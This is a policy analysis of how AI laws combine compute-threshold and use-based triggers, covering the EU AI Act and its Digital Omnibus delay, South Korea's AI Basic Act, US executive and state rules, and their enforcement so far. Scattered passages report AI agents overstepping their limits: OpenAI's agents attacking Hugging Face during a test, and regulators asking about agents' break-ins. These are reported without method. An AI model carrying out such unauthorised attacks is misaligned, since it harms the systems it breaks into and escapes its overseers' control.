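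Whether a rule joins its criteria with "and" or "or" determines whether it addresses the critics' complaint. A rule covering models that are above 10^25 FLOP *and* used in health care would apply to a frontier chatbot that advises nurses but not to Epic's first sepsis formula. A rule with "or" would also cover the formula, but its maker should not face the same requirements as a frontier developer, because a hospital gains nothing from a bioweapons test on a logistic regression.

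## Laws that contain both kinds of trigger

The EU AI Act can cover an AI product because of its use or because of the compute used to train it, and it attaches different duties to each. It doesn't require the maker of a hospital scoring formula to test for bioweapons knowledge or the developer of a frontier model to show that the model can detect sepsis, though both have duties under the Act. South Korea also has both triggers in one law, while American states have put them in separate laws.

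### How the EU Act classifies systems and models

The Act's use-based rules cover AI systems, which are finished products, and its compute threshold covers the general-purpose models inside some of them. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of its product or its use. The product route applies if an EU safety law listed in Annex I covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it before sale. These laws cover products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. For the use route, Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

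A company can claim an exemption from Annex III if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act with the July 2026 changes, shows that the company must write down its reasons before selling the system and still register it. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, never qualifies for the exemption.

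The Commission can add uses to Annex III on its own, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would take an amendment by the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

Under the compute trigger, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The argument would therefore probably fail for a very capable model, even if the developer sold it only for a harmless use such as drafting advertisements.

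Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The Commission must change the 10^25 threshold if it stops reflecting the state of the art, according to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk. It can do this without a new law, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its threshold.

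Before it designates a model individually, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of registered users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes that it has a high impact on the EU market. This presumption satisfies only one criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months if it has new reasons.

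The user criterion applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't answer the reliability-focused critics. The Commission couldn't designate a sepsis formula even if every hospital in Europe used it.

### A small sepsis predictor

Suppose a company sells European hospitals a logistic regression like Epic's first sepsis model. The model does only one thing, so the rules on general-purpose models do not apply. The Act can still cover it as a medical device, because EU law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

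The formula first has to count as AI. It probably does, since the Act's definition includes systems that infer predictions from their inputs, but lawyers have disputed this for similar formulas such as OxRec. A new annex on the bodies that assess AI products lists systems that process structured data, which suggests that legislators were not thinking only of large neural networks. Michigan's wage-averaging rule would be a harder case because, although Annex III covers benefits decisions, the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

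The company selling the predictor must manage the predictor's risks, use suitable data, and test the system before sale against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The data must reflect the setting in which hospitals will use the predictor, which addresses Frazier and Reddie's worry about models trained on the wrong hospitals' records. The company must also record how much compute it used, although the figure has no legal effect for a system like this.

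The Act does not set a minimum level of performance. A European vendor could decide in advance that its model need only detect a third of sepsis cases, about the share that Epic's first model detected in the Michigan study. The outside assessor would then have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

The hospital must assign competent staff to oversee the predictor, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the predictor endangers patients, it must stop using the predictor and inform the vendor and the authorities. But the Act's list of duties for users does not include testing a system on local records first. That is a serious gap for this kind of product, since Epic's first model performed much better at some health systems than at others.

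Medical-device law and the AI Act both require risk management and documentation, so the vendor may combine the paperwork. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives enough protection to relax the Act's requirements.

The hospital's duties also depend on why the system is high-risk. Annex III lists systems for triage of emergency patients. If the vendor sold the predictor for that purpose, a public hospital would have to assess its effect on fundamental rights, register its use and tell patients about it. These duties do not apply to a system that is high-risk only as a medical device, even if it runs the same formula on equally sick patients in another ward.

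A hospital that builds a predictor for its own patients might avoid the product route. Medical-device law exempts some software that hospitals make for themselves from outside assessment, so that software doesn't meet one of the conditions in Article 6. An in-house predictor would pose the same risk to patients as a commercial one, or possibly a greater risk.

### A hiring tool built on a large model

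Suppose a software company uses another firm's model, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to an employer. Both triggers apply, but to different companies.

| Company | Why the Act applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure; document it for regulators and for companies that build on it |
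| Software company | Recruitment is in Annex III | Manage the tool's risks; check its data for bias; test and register it; monitor it after sale |
| Employer | Uses a high-risk system | Follow the instructions; assign a competent person to oversee the tool; keep logs; inform workers' representatives and applicants |

The software company could hardly claim an exemption, because ranking applicants involves profiling them. A public employer would also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, but most private employers would not.

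The software company depends on the developer for information about the model. Annex XII lists the minimum information the developer must provide, including details of the model's architecture, number of parameters, formats, licence and training data. Error rates and the results of bias tests are not on the list, although the developer has a more general duty to help customers understand the model's limitations. *Article 25* also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the software company needs. The EU strengthened this rule in July by explicitly naming AI models. A start-up may still have little bargaining power with one of the world's largest AI developers.

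If the developer shares too little, the software company can complain to the Commission (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*). A national authority investigating the tool can also ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, to obtain the missing information. Within 30 days, the office must pass on what it considers relevant. Neither route would exist if the law covered only the employer and the seller of the tool.

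The developer's tests may not help much with hiring. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives harmful discrimination at scale as an example of systemic risk. But according to the Center for Data Innovation, the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance focuses on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could follow the code without testing how its model ranks people who took time off to look after a child. The software company has to run that test, but if the fault lies in the model, it can only work around the problem or change supplier.

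Some reporting duties overlap. A breach of discrimination law counts as a serious incident, so the employer would have to tell the software company and a national authority, the software company would have to file its own report, and the model developer might have to inform the AI Office. This duplication has some value because, if 40 hiring tools used the same model and each made a similar mistake, the AI Office could see a pattern that a national authority with one report would miss.

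Who supervises the hiring tool also depends on who made it. The AI Office alone would supervise the tool if the same company made the model, and a national authority would if a different company did. Two almost identical products could therefore face different regulators.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a think tank on European regulation, observes that real supply chains are often more complex and change faster than the roles in the Act allow for. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, but the Act doesn't define a separate role for fine-tuners. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP,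 that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody would use that much compute to adapt a model to CVs, so a specialist that adapted one would normally be just another supplier, even if its changes introduced the bias.

The use-based trigger works better than a compute threshold for a product made of many parts. Hooker asked whether governments would add up the compute of several models chained together. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) that the Commission's draft guidelines count several small components as one system if together they influence a hiring decision. A vendor therefore could not escape the hiring rules by dividing its tool into pieces.

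### A large model with no stated use

If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and puts it online for anyone to download without suggesting any uses for it, the developer has no high-risk duties. This is because the Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Gebru and colleagues warned about this loophole when the draft Act covered only uses. The compute threshold closes much of it by requiring the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply even before anyone has found a use for the model.

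Releasing the model as open source does not remove those duties. But if the developer had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission had not designated the model, the Act's open-source exemption would remove most of the documentation requirements. The developer would mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Duties can also pass to whoever gives a general product a high-risk purpose. An employer that uses a chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a company that sells hiring software. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. The employer could then be responsible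 for testing a product it barely understands.

This exception has some justification, since a developer can't prepare documents for every use a customer might invent, and an employer that ignores a plain warning deserves less help. But the applicants didn't choose the chatbot or read its terms. The Commission's draft guidelines, as Secure Privacy describes them, would at least stop a developer from relying on a disclaimer to keep a product out of the high-risk category if its marketing invites high-risk use.

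The Act's use-based list doesn't cover confiding in a chatbot at home, which is the situation behind many of the lawsuits against OpenAI. Emotional support is not one of the eight areas, so the Commission could not simply add it. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's age or disability offer some protection, and they apply to systems of any size. The chatbot must also make clear that it is a machine. Further protection depends largely on whether the underlying model is above the compute threshold and whether the Commission treats the danger to users as a systemic risk.

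### Drafting problems where the triggers meet

The Act is unclear about how it applies to unreleased models. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. But it also requires developers to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross 10^25, and to assess systemic risks that may come from development. Under a narrow reading, the AI Office could do little about an unreleased model that attacked another company during a test, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This ambiguity matters because early warning is the main advantage of a compute threshold.

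The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, yet the European Commission may designate a less advanced model partly because it has many users. The Commission wrote in its 2024 explanation that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or the software around them. A developer facing designation for popularity alone could reply that its model lacks the capabilities the definition requires.

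The Act also treats free models inconsistently. Article 53 exempts developers of free models below the threshold from giving technical information to companies that build on those models. Article 25 requires suppliers to make written agreements with the makers of high-risk systems. It exempts free software tools but not free general-purpose models, although a developer whose model has been downloaded by thousands of people would struggle to sign an agreement with each of them.

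The same article may contain a simple drafting mistake. It protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 requires no disclosure. The duty on suppliers to share information is in paragraph 4, which the protection does not mention.

Legislators could fix each of these faults while keeping both triggers. Most of the faults arise because the compute rules cover models and the use-based rules cover systems, so someone has to decide where a model ends and a system begins.

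### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). It covers high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Officials described its safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, although the EU's duties on large models already applied.

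High-impact AI is the use-based category. It includes AI for energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear power, criminal investigation, recruitment, lending, transport, public services and schools, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Companies must protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), they must also "make efforts" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, a weaker duty than the EU's requirement for public bodies.

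Korea's compute threshold for high-performance AI is 10^26 FLOP. According to Cooley, the figure comes from the science ministry's legislative notice for the enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the details of the Act. Companies whose systems exceed the threshold may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect its users. The provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have systemic-risk duties in the EU, but the model would be below the Korean threshold.

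Because a decree sets the compute threshold, the government can change it without a new statute. A decree can also extend the use-based list. In CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list ends with any other area that significantly affects life, physical safety or basic rights and that a presidential decree specifies. The Korean government could therefore add emotional support by chatbots, which the European Commission can't do by itself. A government that disliked the law could also use decrees to weaken both triggers.

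In Korea, a company unsure whether its product is high-impact can formally ask the ministry to confirm, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. In the EU, the vendor classifies its own system and regulators may check later. The Korean procedure offers more certainty but could become slow if thousands of companies applied.

Korea's Act is vaguer about supply chains. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that the Act distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use a developer's AI in their own products and services. But *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that the statute gives little detail on which company in the chain each duty applies to and leaves that to the decree and guidelines. The compute threshold adds to the uncertainty because it applies to systems, not models. Under a literal reading, a hiring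 tool built on a model above the 10^26 threshold might itself be high-performance AI, and its small vendor might then have frontier safety duties.

Critics of the Act disagree about its main fault. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the draft decree put industrial promotion so far ahead of oversight that regulation became largely symbolic. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects that the Act's broad definitions cover ordinary tools and that compute thresholds are blunt, and it favours oversight based on performance. Both criticisms could be right, in which case the rules cover too much and are still too weak in practice.

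### Executive Order 14110

The 2023 US executive order was the first working example of a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and it also contained use-based measures. It directed federal agencies to prepare guidance on discrimination in hiring by government contractors and on automated systems for public benefits, and the White House budget office to set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

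The order did little to connect the two parts. Its reporting duty did not require developers of large models to give a benefits agency or a contractor the information needed to test a product built on those models. Most of the use-based measures were instructions to officials, so they affected private companies only indirectly.

After President Trump revoked the order, the budget office issued new instructions in April 2025 that kept minimum safeguards for high-impact uses of AI by federal agencies. No federal rule replaced the reporting requirement for large models. Trump could end both triggers at once because they depended on a president's order, and separate orders would have been just as easy to revoke.

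### Separate laws in American states

California regulates frontier models through SB 53 and automated decisions through separate rules written by its privacy agency. The automated decision rules cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. These businesses must notify people and give them some rights to opt out or find out how the software was used. The rules may not cover a tool that only advises a manager who really makes the decision.

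In Illinois, SB 315 covers frontier developers, and amendments to the state's Human Rights Act cover employers. The amendments prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and require them to tell workers about its use. They do not prescribe how to test a hiring tool, but an employer that may be liable for its effects has good reason to ask the supplier for evidence that the tool does not discriminate.

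Colorado has a statute on automated decisions, SB26-189, but is not among the three states with frontier laws. Separate laws let a state adopt whichever trigger its legislators can agree on. But a state may pass only one of them, and a frontier law alone gives residents no new protection from a faulty hiring tool.

Here is how the three examples would fare in the EU, Korea and California.

| Example | EU | South Korea | California |
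|---|---|---|---|
| Small sepsis predictor | High-risk as a medical device | Probably high-impact | Probably outside both sets of rules if doctors make the decisions |
| Hiring tool on a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Tool is high-risk; model presumed to pose systemic risk | Tool is probably high-impact; model is below the line | Employer has duties if the tool replaces human judgement; model is below the line |
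| Free model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | High-performance | Frontier model, with heavier duties if the developer has enough revenue |

In California, the largest gap in the rules is between the model developer and the employer. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a report at release that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but it does not require the developer to answer a hiring vendor's questions or help the vendor test for bias. If the model was trained with less than 10^26 operations, there may be no report at all. The vendor can still bargain for information, and discrimination law gives its customers a reason to insist on it, but no regulator is specifically responsible for getting it for them.

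### One law or two

Shared definitions are an advantage of a single law. The EU's definition of a serious incident applies to both high-risk systems and the largest models, and a single death meets it. California's frontier law uses a far narrower definition of catastrophic risk, so an injury caused by a hiring or medical tool is not added to the record on the model behind it. A single law can also require model developers to share information with vendors, and regulators to share it with each other.

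But a shared definition may not suit model developers. The EU defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system, yet it requires model developers to report such incidents. Once a model is inside somebody else's product, its developer may not learn about a harmful decision unless the vendor or a customer reports it.

Supporters of separate laws want each law to have a clear purpose. The Center for Data Innovation wants frontier laws to stay focused on models with exceptional capabilities and leave discrimination and data misuse to other rules. The laws may also need different kinds of rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to begin with disclosure for frontier models, but a weaker one for hiring or sepsis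 software, whose common faults researchers have known about for years and could test for now.

The two kinds of trigger also call for different expertise, since someone who can judge whether a model could attack a power grid may know nothing about employment law. A single statute can still divide the work between regulators. The EU AI Act assigns supervision of most hiring tools to national authorities and of the largest models to the AI Office. This division requires rules about who supervises what, some of which depend on whether two products have the same owner.

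Supporters of separate laws also worry that if one part of a combined law fails, the other will fail too. That happened with Executive Order 14110. In the EU, by contrast, the amending law described in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in force. The Act gives its chapters different starting dates, so legislators could delay one without suspending the other. In Korea, a change of decree could weaken both triggers without any change to the statute. The risk depends more on how easily a government can change the rules than on how many statutes contain them.

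A state with separate laws could also connect them. California could require frontier developers to disclose known failures to companies that build tools for automated decisions, and let the privacy agency request test results from the office that receives incident reports. That would provide much of the EU's supply-chain protection without merging the statutes. But to help the applicants in the hiring example, the disclosure duty would have to cover models below the 10^26 threshold, because vendors need to know about faults in models of any size.

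## How the two kinds of trigger have fared in practice

The EU put a compute threshold and use-based rules into the same Act, but they have taken effect at different speeds. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to start the same day, but six days earlier an amending law postponed them by 16 months.

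Reliability-focused critics feared this sort of outcome. Two triggers can be compatible in principle, but lawmakers and regulators may still spend most of their time on one of them. The dates are easier to establish than whether this imbalance caused the EU to delay its high-risk rules.

### What the EU postponed

The European Union amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments did not change the existing duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

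| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to investigate and fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Notices for chatbots, labels for AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Mostly unchanged; generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
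| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement could exempt some products for much longer than 16 months. The high-risk duties generally apply to a system already on sale only if its design changes significantly after the start date, and the Omnibus clarifies that later copies of the same system are exempt too. A vendor that began selling a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could sell the same tool to new private employers in 2030 without meeting the duties. Vendors that frequently update their software may lose this exemption. A simple formula can stay the same for years, as Epic's first sepsis model did, so the exemption may last longest for the kind of system the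 critics worry about most.

The Omnibus also narrowed the rules for products. Its new definition of a safety component excludes parts that only assist the user or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger people or property. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery to machinery law, under which the Commission must write matching requirements that apply by August 2028.

Not every use-based rule weakened. The new bans on sexual images and child abuse material apply to systems of any size. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) contrasts their quick start with the delay for high-risk systems.

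### Staff, guidance and first steps in enforcement

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. The Commission asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to these two teams, the teams would have only 110 people. But the advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

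The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many break-ins their agents had carried out, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

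Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during a developer's own tests, so the first big case could depend on the research exemption. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

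Enforcement of the high-risk rules depends mainly on national governments, which have been slow to prepare. Each had until 2 August 2025 to name one authority to police AI products and another to oversee the bodies that assess them. By 17 June 2026, only 9 of the 27 member states had named both, according to a count by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Another 12 had named one or had plans pending, and 6 had named neither. By contrast, the law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* describes governments as having complied. The two accounts may differ partly because a government can list existing product-safety bodies before it passes a law giving them the new powers.

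Guidance is also unfinished. Uuk notes that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. The Commission has until August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with existing product law, and until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale. A vendor planning for December 2027 may therefore get some of this guidance only three months ahead.

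### South Korea, Colorado and California

South Korea's compute-based and use-based rules both took effect on 22 January 2026. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, which are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The grace period covers the whole Act, so it favors neither trigger, and the first year provides little evidence of which one the government will enforce more strictly.

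Colorado's use-based law has fared worse. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings in May 2024, and it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, a special session of the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. In 2026, legislators replaced it with SB26-189, the state's current statute on automated decisions. Colorado had no competing law on frontier models.

In California, SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the duties depend heavily on what companies promise in their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and read its framework differently. Letting companies set the details is a weakness in the law, because it is harder to show that a developer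 has broken a vague commitment.

The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' attacks is a bigger step. But if the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside SB 53, the suit must rest on other law and would be poor evidence that the compute trigger works.

The yearly review of SB 53's definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, has not produced a report yet. It will cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, so both the compute threshold and the revenue test are open to revision. The list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition excludes many break-ins that injure nobody.

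Singer and colleagues argue that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, will shape California's approach for years. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the state is also about to start approving independent organisations to verify AI risks.

### Testing the crowding-out hypothesis

If work on frontier models takes a lot of time and staff away from rules on everyday systems, we would expect places with compute rules to delay or weaken their use-based rules more often than places without compute rules. We would also expect staff to move from everyday systems to frontier models, and delays to tend to follow bursts of concern about frontier models.

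The comparison between places does not support the hypothesis.

| Place | Compute rule | What happened to its broad use-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Since August 2025 | Postponed by 12 to 16 months, with some bans added |
| South Korea | Since January 2026 | Took effect on the same day |
| California | Since January 2026 | Approved in September 2025; main duties start in January 2027 |
| Illinois | From January 2027 | Took effect in January 2026 |
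| Colorado | None | Postponed, then replaced |
| Virginia | None | Governor vetoed the bill in March 2025 |
| Texas | None | Legislators dropped most duties on private businesses before passing a law in 2025 |

All three places without a compute rule delayed, rejected or cut back their use-based rules, as did one of the four places with a compute rule. A government can strengthen both kinds of rule at around the same time, as California and Illinois did. California approved its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions in the same month that the governor signed SB 53. Illinois's rules on AI in employment were already in force when it passed a frontier law.

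California's record gives some reason for concern about use-based rules. The privacy agency narrowed its rules in 2025 after businesses and Governor Newsom objected. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill to limit how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He argued partly that the agency's new rules should have a chance to work first, so one use-based rule seems to have made it harder to pass another.

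Seven places are too few for a firm conclusion. If four of the seven had been hit by setbacks at random, all three places without a compute rule would be among those four about 11 percent of the time. Counting Korea's grace period as a setback raises that to 29 percent. Adding other American states that rejected use-based bills could also change the pattern. The outcomes are not independent either, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California's frontier law and many of the same companies lobby in all seven places.

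Even so, California and Illinois are enough to show that a frontier law doesn't always block use-based rules, and Colorado shows that use-based rules can run into trouble without one. But these cases can't rule out a small effect, such as delaying work on hiring rules by a few months. Three years is also a short time to judge, because several of the laws have not yet taken effect and regulators have barely enforced the others.

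Use-based rules can also fail after they take effect. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, before any government had adopted a compute threshold for AI. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies that the city had already reviewed, where the city had found one problem. The city's consumer agency has little to do with frontier models, so its poor record is better explained by a lack of expertise and by its reliance on complaints from people who seldom know that software has assessed them.

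### Other explanations for the delays

The EU's official explanation is that technical standards and national authorities were late. Standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. Without them, the maker of a hiring tool has to work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or suitable data. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, the delay made costs higher than legislators had expected.

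The dates in the first table support this explanation. The Act's bans and labelling rules also depend on how people use AI, and they went ahead roughly on time without waiting for such standards. If legislators had lost interest in everyday uses, they would have had little reason to add new bans. In May 2023, about seven months before negotiators agreed on the compute threshold, the Commission also asked Europe's standards bodies to start work. Those bodies rely heavily on industry experts, most of whom would not otherwise have been working on frontier rules.

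But the Commission was itself responsible for some of the late work. It could have adopted common specifications in place of the missing standards, and it missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The AI Office had spent much of 2025 on guidelines and a code of practice for general-purpose models. The code came out about ten weeks late, but in time for the duties to begin on schedule. If the work on models crowded out other work, it most plausibly did so here, because the same office was responsible for both jobs. Records of how its staff divided their time could show whether this happened.

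Alarm about the Hugging Face attack can't have caused the delay. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and legislators adopted it on 8 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack later that month.

Industry lobbying probably contributed to the delay of the high-risk rules, but it does not explain why the EU treated them differently from the rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, yet the duties on models still began the next month. The number of businesses affected is a better explanation. The model rules burden a few dozen developers, many of them American, while the high-risk rules affect hospitals, banks and employers throughout Europe. Even leasing companies are affected, because many of them score their customers' credit,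 and their trade association, Leaseurope, explained the new dates in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission said it wanted to cut compliance costs and give businesses more time.

Supervision is harder for the same reason. A single office can start questioning model developers on the day its powers begin, but high-risk rules need authorities in 27 countries and enough approved bodies to assess products. If CMS's 2,000 authorities each assigned one person to AI, they would need almost 28 times as many people as the AI Office's two main teams had in July.

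American federal pressure is a more plausible explanation for the state delays than for the European one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's for criticism. That may have encouraged Colorado to replace its law in 2026, but it cannot explain the state's postponement four months before the order. Congress had considered blocking state AI laws in mid-2025, which could have made Colorado's legislators more cautious, although the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 before they voted for the postponement.

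Trump has also attacked the EU's digital rules. According to Soares, he threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google €890 million under a competition law. But in the Omnibus, legislators kept the duties on large models, which fall mainly on American companies, and delayed the rules that burden European businesses more. If fear of American retaliation had driven the Omnibus, they should have postponed the duties on large models first.

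### Reactions from critics and defenders

The loudest opponents of the EU delay have blamed deregulation. In November 2025, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions campaigned against the Commission's wider package of digital changes, which they called a historic retreat from digital rights. They complained that companies had persuaded governments to weaken protections. They did not argue that regulators were spending too much time on frontier models, so their campaign supports the lobbying explanation more than the crowding-out one.

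Ramzanali and Lenhart come closer to the critics' argument. They write that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete", and they want Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition, surveillance and data protection. They say Congress had neglected these problems for decades before anyone proposed regulating frontier models. If so, frontier laws are unlikely to have caused the neglect, though they could give Congress an excuse to continue it.

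Defenders of the frontier rules have mostly asked for stronger enforcement. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urged the Commission to use its full powers against developers and to build the capacity to check their claims about compute and test results. According to Uuk's summary, the letter concentrates on frontier models. Advocacy groups can reasonably specialise, but leaders who heard only from such groups would hear little about hiring tools.

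Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the AI Office should focus its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. This makes sense for an office that can't investigate everyone, but it means postponing other work, and the AI Office still has to finish its guidance on high-risk systems. The Commission expects to fill about 40 new posts in its compliance and AI safety units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If most of them go to supervising models and the high-risk guidance is delayed again before December 2027, the critics will have much better evidence of crowding out.
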